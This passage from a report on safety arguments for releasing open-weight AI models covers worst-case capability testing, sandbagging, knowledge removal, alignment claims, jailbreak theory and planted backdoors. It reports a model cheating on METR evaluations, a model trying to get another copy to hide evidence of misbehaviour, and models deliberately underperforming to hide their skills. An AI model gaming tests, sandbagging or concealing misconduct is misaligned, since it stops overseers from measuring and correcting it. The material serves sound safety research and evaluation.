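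The study's exact results are also somewhat uncertain. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, whereas the model card gives figures for the release version. They report that models made some progress on the simulated networks when given hints, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with hints. They also put fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge, while the model card ranks o3 first. These discrepancies are too small to change the main conclusion, but they show that a release decision should not depend on a gap of a few points.

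The comparison with other open models has a different problem. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to near its best but did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking. The same treatment might have improved the other models and reduced or eliminated gpt-oss's lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek. The omission therefore tends to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do, which is the safer direction for a developer deciding whether to publish. In a closer comparison, they ran the released gpt-oss without browsing and found that another open model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

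OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. This claim is about marginal risk and would be a poor basis for a long series of releases. If each new model is allowed to score three points above the best existing one, ten releases could raise the level by 30 points without any developer taking a large step. Wallace and colleagues make this argument themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

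### Worst-case testing in 2026

In 2026, Tse and colleagues recommended worst-case testing in general, calling tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal states. OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning, but Tse and colleagues list many other changes an attacker might make, such as editing the weights directly, merging the model with another or removing parts of it. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in training, tools or the form of release. Z.AI followed a staged version of this approach with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and it published the weights only after completing the safety evaluations.

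Tse and colleagues would decide how much to test an open model by comparing it with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified evaluation. This saves effort on weak models, but it could become too lenient as closed models improve, because a model well below the best may still be able to help a novice do serious harm. A developer would also need a fixed threshold to catch such a model.

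By April 2026 the leading models had moved well beyond the levels in the gpt-oss study. That month, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the API's biological content filter switched off. The models exceeded all expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests and also did well on agentic tasks, though those results were less conclusive. These tests differ from the ones in the table above, so the scores are not directly comparable. But o3 is no longer a frontier model, and a developer who wants to know what a new release would add must compare it with current models. The comparison with o3 is still useful for judging whether a model is below High.

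Open models did not keep up in every field. NIST, the US standards agency, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target, in none of 41 samples, while the models with the strongest cyber skills averaged 20 of 41. The difference is large, but if the samples were independent and equally difficult, a true success rate of up to about 7% would still be consistent with Kimi K3's result at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a weights-level claim with this result, a developer would also have to show that fine-tuning and better tools could not raise the score much.

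NIST's tasks are harder and more realistic than most capture-the-flag challenges, which weakens one common objection to proxy tests. Its simulated corporate network has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 also lagged on this task. Long tasks like this test the planning and persistence that gpt-oss lacked, and a developer can learn more about real attacks from a failure on them than from a failure on a short puzzle.

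GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI coding assistants reduce the skill needed to fine-tune specialised biology models, a task that used to require time and experience in computational biology. Some developers of such models leave hazardous data out of training, but common techniques can recover some of the missing knowledge, as Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* explains. A developer therefore has to include help from other AI systems when estimating an attacker's resources. One person with a good coding assistant may now be able to do work that only a professional team could do in 2025, even if the computing costs the same.

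## How far and how long does a worst-case test hold?

A failed attempt to get a dangerous score out of a model is reassuring only if the attempt would probably have succeeded on a dangerous model. Let p be the probability, before the test, that an adversary within budget B could reach the danger threshold k. Let q be the probability that the testers would also reach k if the adversary could. Once the testers have failed, the remaining probability that the adversary could succeed is:

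p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the probability p that the model has the skill is 30% before testing. If the testers had a 50% chance of finding the skill in a model that has it, their failure to find it lowers the probability to about 18%. If they had a 95% chance, the probability falls to about 2%. Repeating a weak test adds little, because whatever made the testers miss the skill the first time will probably make them miss it again.

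Goemans and colleagues name two reasons why testers may miss a skill a model has. The testers may not try hard enough, or the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The template for cyberattacks has no argument for its assumption that these are the only reasons. Even a test that avoids both problems only measures what people can do with the weights at the time, and someone may find a better method later.

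### Too little effort

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model weights on the same day in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and a model's score depends partly on how many moves it needs compared with people. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffolding and 99.9% with a different version of the scaffolding.

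The standard scaffolding lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other version uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffolding and 98.6% with the other at the maximum effort setting, and 17.5% and 98.0% at the low setting, so the gap did not come from extra reasoning effort. The other version also cost less at every setting, so testers who stayed with the standard one would have got a much lower score even if they had spent more money. If 80% had been a danger threshold, they would have concluded that Astra was well below it.

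OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffolding discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI changed both settings to the ones it uses in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

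ARC Prize keeps its standard scaffolding so that it can compare companies fairly. That works for ranking models, but a weights-level claim has to cover the best setup an adversary could build, so testers should try several setups and use the highest score. They should also read the records of failed runs, which is how OpenAI found the fault. Better memory would probably help less with a single answer about a pathogen than with a long cyberattack, where the attacker, like a player of these puzzle games, has to remember what worked many steps ago.

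Scoring rules can matter as much as scaffolding. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried in June to measure Sol's time horizon. This is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task it submitted code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

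| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The first estimate would support a developer's claim that Sol's horizon was below 50 hours, but the other two would not. METR considers none of the three robust. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, so the testers' score S may exceed C, the true worst case. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

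A developer should therefore choose the scoring rule before the test, then repair and rerun any task the model cheated on. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, because other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI agreed with the long-term trend. Evidence from different kinds of test is useful because a single fault is less likely to affect all of it.

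### Skills that a model hides

A malicious developer could train a model to sandbag, and a careless one might do so by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. A model might also sandbag strategically, to avoid the consequences of a high score. Testers cannot easily check their methods against a skill that nobody knows the model has, so researchers hide a skill themselves and then see how much of it they can recover.

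In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. The models' scores with the password showed how much skill there was to recover.

On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each one gives the model less information. A skill hidden by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to recover, so in a small experiment the researchers trained some models with the password from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data, but fine-tuning still recovered the skill.

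Training on demonstrations worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. With examples from a weaker model, scores stayed below those achieved with the password, however many examples the researchers used. When they had no demonstrations but could grade answers, reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding skill. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Both failures could affect tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model is better than its human demonstrators, training on their examples may not bring out its full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar criticism of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

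Finding out which models are sandbagging is harder than recovering their skills. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models for another team to examine. Two hid skills, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The examiners spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, and classified only one of the five correctly. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, the total rose to two.

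Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which is partly why the examiners found it hard to tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. This difficulty matters little for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know the highest score, not why an earlier score was lower.

Demonstrations removed the sandbagging only if they came from the task on which the model was sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing did not remove it. Worst-case tests usually begin by removing refusals, but a helpful-only model may answer every question and still give deliberately poor answers, so testers should not assume that it is showing its full skill. The examiners could also use demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. A company that tests its own most capable model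 may have no stronger model to provide them.

Later experiments suggest that testers should not rely on fine-tuning alone. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two password-locked versions of a Mistral model. Accuracy varied widely between runs and averaged between 18% and 39%, depending on the version and the type of fine-tuning. When given five solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the same models scored 51% and 58%. Fine-tuning worked better on another Mistral model, which its makers had trained to withhold knowledge in a different way. That model scored 55% to 58% after fine-tuning and 27% with five examples.

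The benchmarks in this study were multiple-choice, which may explain why a few demonstrations achieved less here than in the auditing game. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a tester who saw only the 18% score could easily have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject.

Other methods also work on some models and fail on others. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that random changes to a model's weights raised its score when a prompt had told it to underperform. When Niyigaba and colleagues tried this on their password-locked models, accuracy was only about 16%. The method in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models but was unreliable on coding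 tasks with a general reasoning model. Since no method works best in every case, testers should use several and keep the highest score.

A password-locked model follows a simple rule, and a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might behave differently. Its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging, or it could adapt and resist the training. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. They also expected that a model could defeat fine-tuning only after a sudden jump in capability, which developers might notice by comparing the model with earlier ones in the same family.

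There is more reason for concern now. OpenAI told METR of incidents involving Sol that included attempts to make another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these fairly obvious attempts. It would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. (Models that behave better when they suspect a test cause a similar problem for claims about alignment.)

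### Improvement after the test

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, describes the general problem. People can improve a model's scaffolding, tools and training, and they can also combine the model with a newer one. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that people learn little about these gains by recovering a password-locked skill, because the skill was already in the model.

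Recent results suggest how much a single improvement in testing can raise a model's score. In July 2026, Sol's score on the public puzzle games almost tripled with the two settings, without any change to the weights. OpenAI's products already used those settings, so the gain came as much from correcting an error in the earlier test as from a new discovery. Niyigaba and colleagues found a newer method. They told the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on a general knowledge test. It scored 20% with five solved examples in the prompt, and 47% after they switched off a few of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Anyone who had tested the model with examples alone would have had to revise the result.

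These are single jumps, measured on particular tests, so they do not give a monthly rate that a developer could apply to another model. A safety claim still has to assume some rate. Suppose that the worst-case score rises by r points a month, and that e is an allowance for what the testers missed. The claim then lasts for:

T = (k − S − e) / r months

The hypothetical model M scored 40 in biology, against a danger threshold of 50. If its testers missed nothing and the score rises by 1 point a month, the 10-point margin lasts ten months. If they missed 4 points, the margin is only 6 points and lasts six months. If the threshold also falls by half a point a month, the margin shrinks by 1.5 points a month and the safety claim holds for four months.

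A smooth rate may also mislead. If nothing improves for three months and then someone publishes scaffolding that adds 12 points, M's claim fails that day, even if the average rise over a year is only 1 point a month. The calculated date is best used as a deadline for a new test, since it does not guarantee that the model is safe until then.

### What an irrevocable release would need

A developer that keeps M behind an API can set the retest date by working back from when the claim expires. If the claim lasts ten months, a new test takes one month and withdrawing the model takes another, the test should begin by the end of month eight. It should begin sooner if someone publishes an important new method. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for AI agents to spot such methods, though some people have reasons to keep their methods secret.

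After an open release, a retest can show that the claim has failed but cannot restore the margin. The developer therefore has to leave enough margin at the start for the whole period that the claim covers:

S ≤ k − e − rT

For a claim of two years, with e = 4 and r = 1, M would have to score at most 50 − 4 − 24 = 22, but it scored 40. For a claim of five years, the highest acceptable score would be −14, so no model could pass. The developer would have to argue that improvement will slow down, or that better defences will raise the threshold in time. It could also argue that other models will by then give attackers the same help, but this is a claim about marginal risk and has the weakness already described.

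Regular retests are still worthwhile after an open release. If a retest showed that M's score had reached 46 earlier than expected, companies that screen DNA orders would have some warning, and the developer could be stricter about its next model.

The sources do not agree on the size of the margin. Goemans and colleagues do not say how cautious a threshold should be. Barrett and colleagues note that standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires, but frontier AI has no such standard. The margin should at least cover statistical error, which was several percentage points on some of the tests Wallace and colleagues ran.

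An allowance for poor scaffolding would be impractical. The two versions in ARC Prize's tests differed by 36 to 81 points at the same effort setting, and an allowance that large would rule out almost any model. Testers have to reduce this error by building better scaffolding. They could estimate the remaining error from hidden skills by testing their own methods. The developer would hide known skills in copies of the model and give the testers the copies without the passwords. If the testers recovered the skill in 19 of 20 copies, that would be some evidence that q is high for simple locks, but it would not show whether they had missed a useful tool.

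The developer should not run all these tests alone. Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers whose explicit task is to find flaws in the safety case. The value of this check depends partly on what the outsiders are allowed to publish. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

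The outsiders should have more freedom when a release is irrevocable. They should be able to fine-tune the model for long enough to try methods the developer did not use, and to publish their conclusion before the release, even if it is unfavourable. Companies have good reasons to protect training details, but less reason to keep worst-case scores secret if anyone will soon be able to download the weights and repeat the test.

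Published costs cover only parts of this work. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on Astra's best run with the standard scaffolding and $18,817 on its best run with the other version. The twelve combinations of scaffolding and effort setting cost about $358,500 in total, for one benchmark and without any fine-tuning. The examiners in the auditing game had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model, not counting the time they spent preparing their methods. Wallace and colleagues do not report what their test of gpt-oss cost, but testers would need a similar budget to match its million-dollar attacker in full, and would have to spend much of it again at each retest.

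## Can a dangerous capability be removed from the weights?

A safety claim about a model's weights is easier to defend if the model never learned the dangerous capability and would be slow to learn it later. An adversary would then have to supply the missing knowledge, not just uncover what the model already had.

Refusal training does not remove a dangerous capability, because the knowledge stays in the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which fine-tuning reversed this training. One team undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with under $200 of computation, and another removed a model's safeguards with about a hundred examples.

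Developers have tried four other methods. They can filter documents on the dangerous subject out of the pre-training data. They can apply unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. They can confine the knowledge to a few parameters during training and then delete those parameters. Or they can train for tamper resistance, adjusting the weights so that later training on the subject makes slow progress.

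### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without documents related to biological weapons. To find those documents efficiently, they had a language model compile a list of suspicious terms. Their strictest filter deleted every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training.

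O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no measurable loss in other subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps, each step being one update of the weights. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training.

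The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, largely stopped the models from doing this. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

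O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can search for a fact can also read it without the model's help. That argument is persuasive for a single fact, but a model that could find and combine facts from fifty papers would still save the attacker a lot of work. A developer who relies on filtering therefore has to state which documents the claim assumes the attacker can get.

### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

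OpenAI also reduced the biology in the training data of gpt-oss, with much less effect. It cut several biology-related datasets by about half and filtered out hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained both to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on the biology tests as its general ability would predict. They concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

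The two results are compatible, mainly because a model trained on half of a large collection may still learn most of what the whole contains. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The benefit of filtering fell quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories remained. O'Brien and colleagues tried to delete nearly everything on their subject and accepted losing many harmless documents.

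The experiments also differed in what they compared and what they tested. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differed only in their training data and safeguards, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many ways, any of which could hide the effect of the cut. Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini also doesn't show what the separate filter for hazardous material achieved. WMDP-Bio mostly tests recall, while some of OpenAI's biology tests involve finding errors in a procedure, which a model may partly do by general reasoning. The gpt-oss result is therefore good evidence against light filtering but little evidence about thorough filtering.

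### Slower relearning

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, knew only as much medicine as an ordinary model would after less than 1/7,000 of the training computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The gain in resistance to relearning was much smaller, since the token-filtered model needed only 13 times as much fine-tuning to recover the medical knowledge as a model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on a subject towards a random pattern.

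Shilov and colleagues developed a version of the deletable-parameter method. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology and trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Its main advantage is that it tolerates labelling errors, because the model tends to store unlabelled biology in the reserved parameters too.

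*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with separate deletable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. When only half the data had labels, deleting modules reduced the model's performance in the removed fields to that of an ordinary model after 60% of its training. Filtering the data instead reduced it only to the 85% level. Much of the performance that remained after deletion probably reflects general skill with language.

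*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with a simple form of tamper-resistance training. Every 50 ordinary training steps were followed by one that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows how many tokens on the removed subject an attacker needed to bring each model to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Method | Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1 billion parameters | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters |
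|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million (on top of filtering) | 13 million |
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 85 to 92 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | Not tested |
| Deleting reserved parameters | Not tested | 92 million |
| Suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million (on top of filtering) | Not tested |

The large difference between the columns probably comes from the target the attacker had to reach. Shilov and colleagues required the model to match one that had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned on medical papers, and their unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, so it was easier to match. Token counts from different studies are therefore a poor basis for ranking the methods.

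Relearning took 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, but the 2.09 million tokens it required are only about 0.01% of that model's pre-training data, or roughly the length of a few hundred research papers. By the end of a longer attack, suppression had lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

### Independent attempts to undo the removal

Defences have often looked weaker when other researchers tested them. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for tamper resistance, notes that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand only several hundred. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that current safeguards leave harmful knowledge from pre-training in the weights, and that attackers can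 reach it without fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that filtering, which had seemed to be the exception, may do little or nothing for tamper resistance. They retested the models from *Deep Ignorance* after making a change to the filtered model that took little compute and left its answers the same but affected how it learned. After brief fine-tuning on WMDP-Bio, the changed model scored 69.3% on the training questions, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the change.

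The results on new questions support a weaker conclusion. The unfiltered model scored 60.0%. The filtered model scored 45.3% before the change and 54.0% after it, so the change closed a little over half of the gap. With three runs per model, the remaining six points may be noise. The fine-tuning was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study.

Rosati and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that does not depend on these scores. They construct a simple model that contains no information about a subject but still learns it in a single training step. Similarly, a Spanish speaker who has never seen Portuguese will probably learn it quickly. Proof that a developer deleted every dangerous document therefore would not show that the model relearns slowly. The developer has to test that separately, which it can do by keeping the deleted documents and fine-tuning the model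 on them.

### Relearning and the adversary's budget

For a claim that covers adversaries with budget B, the full cost of relearning has to exceed B:

computation + data + expert labour > B

Computation is often the smallest part of restoring a removed capability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the properties of proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost no more than about $80. An attacker would need the right protein sequences, but public databases contain many of them.

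Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, given suitable data. They estimate that one of the original fine-tuning runs cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant throughout those runs, so fully undoing the filter might take longer, but they agree that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost.

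O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle to an attack. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good dataset for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. This estimate is a guess, since nobody knows how good the dataset would have to be.

The million-dollar adversary in the gpt-oss study could afford all of this. At $50 for 305 million tokens, a million dollars would buy about 11 times as much training as the *Deep Ignorance* models received in total. No removal method can protect a model that small against such a budget, because the adversary could train a new one.

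A larger model might be better protected. Suppose relearning takes a fraction f of the pre-training cost P, and ignore the cost of data. The developer then needs:

fP > B

The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.055% as many tokens as pre-training. If that fraction were enough for relearning, the cost of pre-training, P, would have to exceed $1.8 billion to stop an adversary with $1 million. The fraction may change with model size. Rathi and Radford found that it fell as their models grew, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose for the basic task of predicting viral proteins. Both studies used models of at most 3 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

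Removal is more useful against adversaries with little money or expertise. A novice may not know which papers to collect, let alone how to fine-tune a model on them. For an open-weight model, this protection lasts only until someone more capable publishes a retrained copy.

### Facts, skills and what is lost

Removal works best on knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable set of documents. A model is unlikely to work out an obscure laboratory finding if it has never read about it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data is much less effective against propensities, such as writing abusive text, because these require no precise knowledge. When they tested another group's models trained without toxic text, the models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour.

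General skills are also hard to remove, because a model learns to program from a vast amount of ordinary code and uses the same skill to repair software and to attack it. Roland and colleagues built their cybersecurity module from research papers and left mainstream programming languages in the rest of the model. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but this doesn't show that the model could not attack a computer. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

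This is a problem for the developer of the hypothetical model M, which scored 70 in cyber against a danger threshold of 50. Deleting documents about hacking might lower the score somewhat. But gpt-oss struggled with the hacking challenges mostly because of general weaknesses, which developers want to fix anyway. To bring M below 50, its developer might have to make it a much worse programmer.

Even in biology, removing a dangerous capability also removes some useful ability. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced their model's scores in biology, the field closest to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also found a loss in biology, which was somewhat larger with suppression than with filtering alone. In the protein models, the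 damage was greatest for proteins from viruses that infect humans, especially retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Many medical researchers would want to study those proteins.

Filtering can also make a model harder to control. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model did not have this problem, and it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model.

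A developer can limit these losses by keeping two versions of the model. With deletable components, one training run produces a complete model for vetted users and a reduced one for publication. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the training data and giving the model access to a restricted database when it works for trusted users. In both cases, the developer would need a safety argument specific to the deployment of the version with the dangerous knowledge.

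## Can a claim about alignment hold in every deployment?

The hypothetical model M scored 70 in cyber, so its developer cannot argue that M is unable to carry out a serious attack. The developer might argue instead that M would not attack anyone, because training gave it a reliable tendency to behave well. This is a trustworthiness argument, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls an alignment safety case.

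Claims about propensity are harder to generalise than claims about capability. If a model fails a task with the best tools and extra training, it will almost certainly fail with worse tools and no training, so one demanding test can cover many deployments. Propensity has no comparable test, because nobody can rank settings by how likely they are to bring out bad behaviour. A model that resists an elaborate temptation in a test may still falsely tell an ordinary user that it has fixed a bug.

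### Retraining

Write b(w, d) for the share of tasks on which a model with weights w misbehaves in deployment d, and b₀ for the highest acceptable share. The weights-level claim about alignment would be:

b(w′, d) ≤ b₀, for every d in D and every w′ that an adversary with budget B can train from w.

This claim is false for current models unless B is tiny, because a small amount of cheap fine-tuning can undo their safety training, as it did with Llama 2-Chat. An adversary needs the missing knowledge to restore a capability that the developer has removed, but needs only examples of the new behaviour to change how M behaves, because M already has the skill.

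People can also damage a model's alignment without meaning to. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on many other questions. The effect is uneven, so a few test questions could easily miss it. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This may help a developer decide which questions to retest, but the developer cannot try fine-tuning on every dataset a customer might use.

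Ordinary training may do less damage. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging work. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 8.7% to 0.3%, then rose to 0.8% after further training in skills such as coding. Most of the improvement remained, but the model had begun to treat its principles slightly more as suggestions than as rules.

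A more modest claim would keep the weights fixed and let only the prompts, tools and tasks vary. It would still be valuable, because it would cover everyone who uses M through an API or downloads M and runs it unchanged.

### Hostile prompts

Even with fixed weights, a user can change a model's behaviour by choosing what it reads. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about how much hostile text this takes. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

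P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence that is more typical of the bad source raises its weight, just as new evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis in Bayes' theorem. Let β be a lower bound on how far such a sentence shifts the odds on average, measured in natural logarithms. The theorem then guarantees that some prompt of about this many sentences will make the model behave almost as badly as the bad source:

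(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

The number ε sets how close "almost" is. If α is one in ten trillion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, seven sentences are enough. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer would add only about 1.4 sentences. If the developer has the model write 100 answers and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about one more sentence. A conversation is somewhat harder to corrupt, because the model's well-behaved replies become part of its input.

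The values of α and β in this example are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. They also tested the prediction on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and prompted the original with the copy's text. The original began behaving badly after about three sentences, close to the predicted length, and a standard prompt telling it to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours they tested, such as disagreeableness, were much milder than an attack on a power grid.

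The theorem assumes that the bad source starts with a nonzero weight α, that its text can be distinguished from the good source's text, and that it stays bad whatever the prompt. If training removed a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply, but no test can show that α is exactly zero. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can enter a long enough prompt. An API provider can limit or screen prompts, but someone who runs downloaded weights can enter any prompt that fits in the context window.

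The result is therefore a strong reason to doubt any claim that M will behave well for every user. It is much less informative about accidents, because it does not show how often users without hostile intent would enter such a prompt.

### Hidden triggers

A model may also misbehave only on inputs that testers would never try. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest trainer can arrange this. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

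The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier and hides a valid signature in the details of chosen applications. Without the key, the bank cannot find even one input on which the classifier differs from an honest one. The backdoor can be added to any classifier, as long as nobody can forge the signatures. It also survives further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights.

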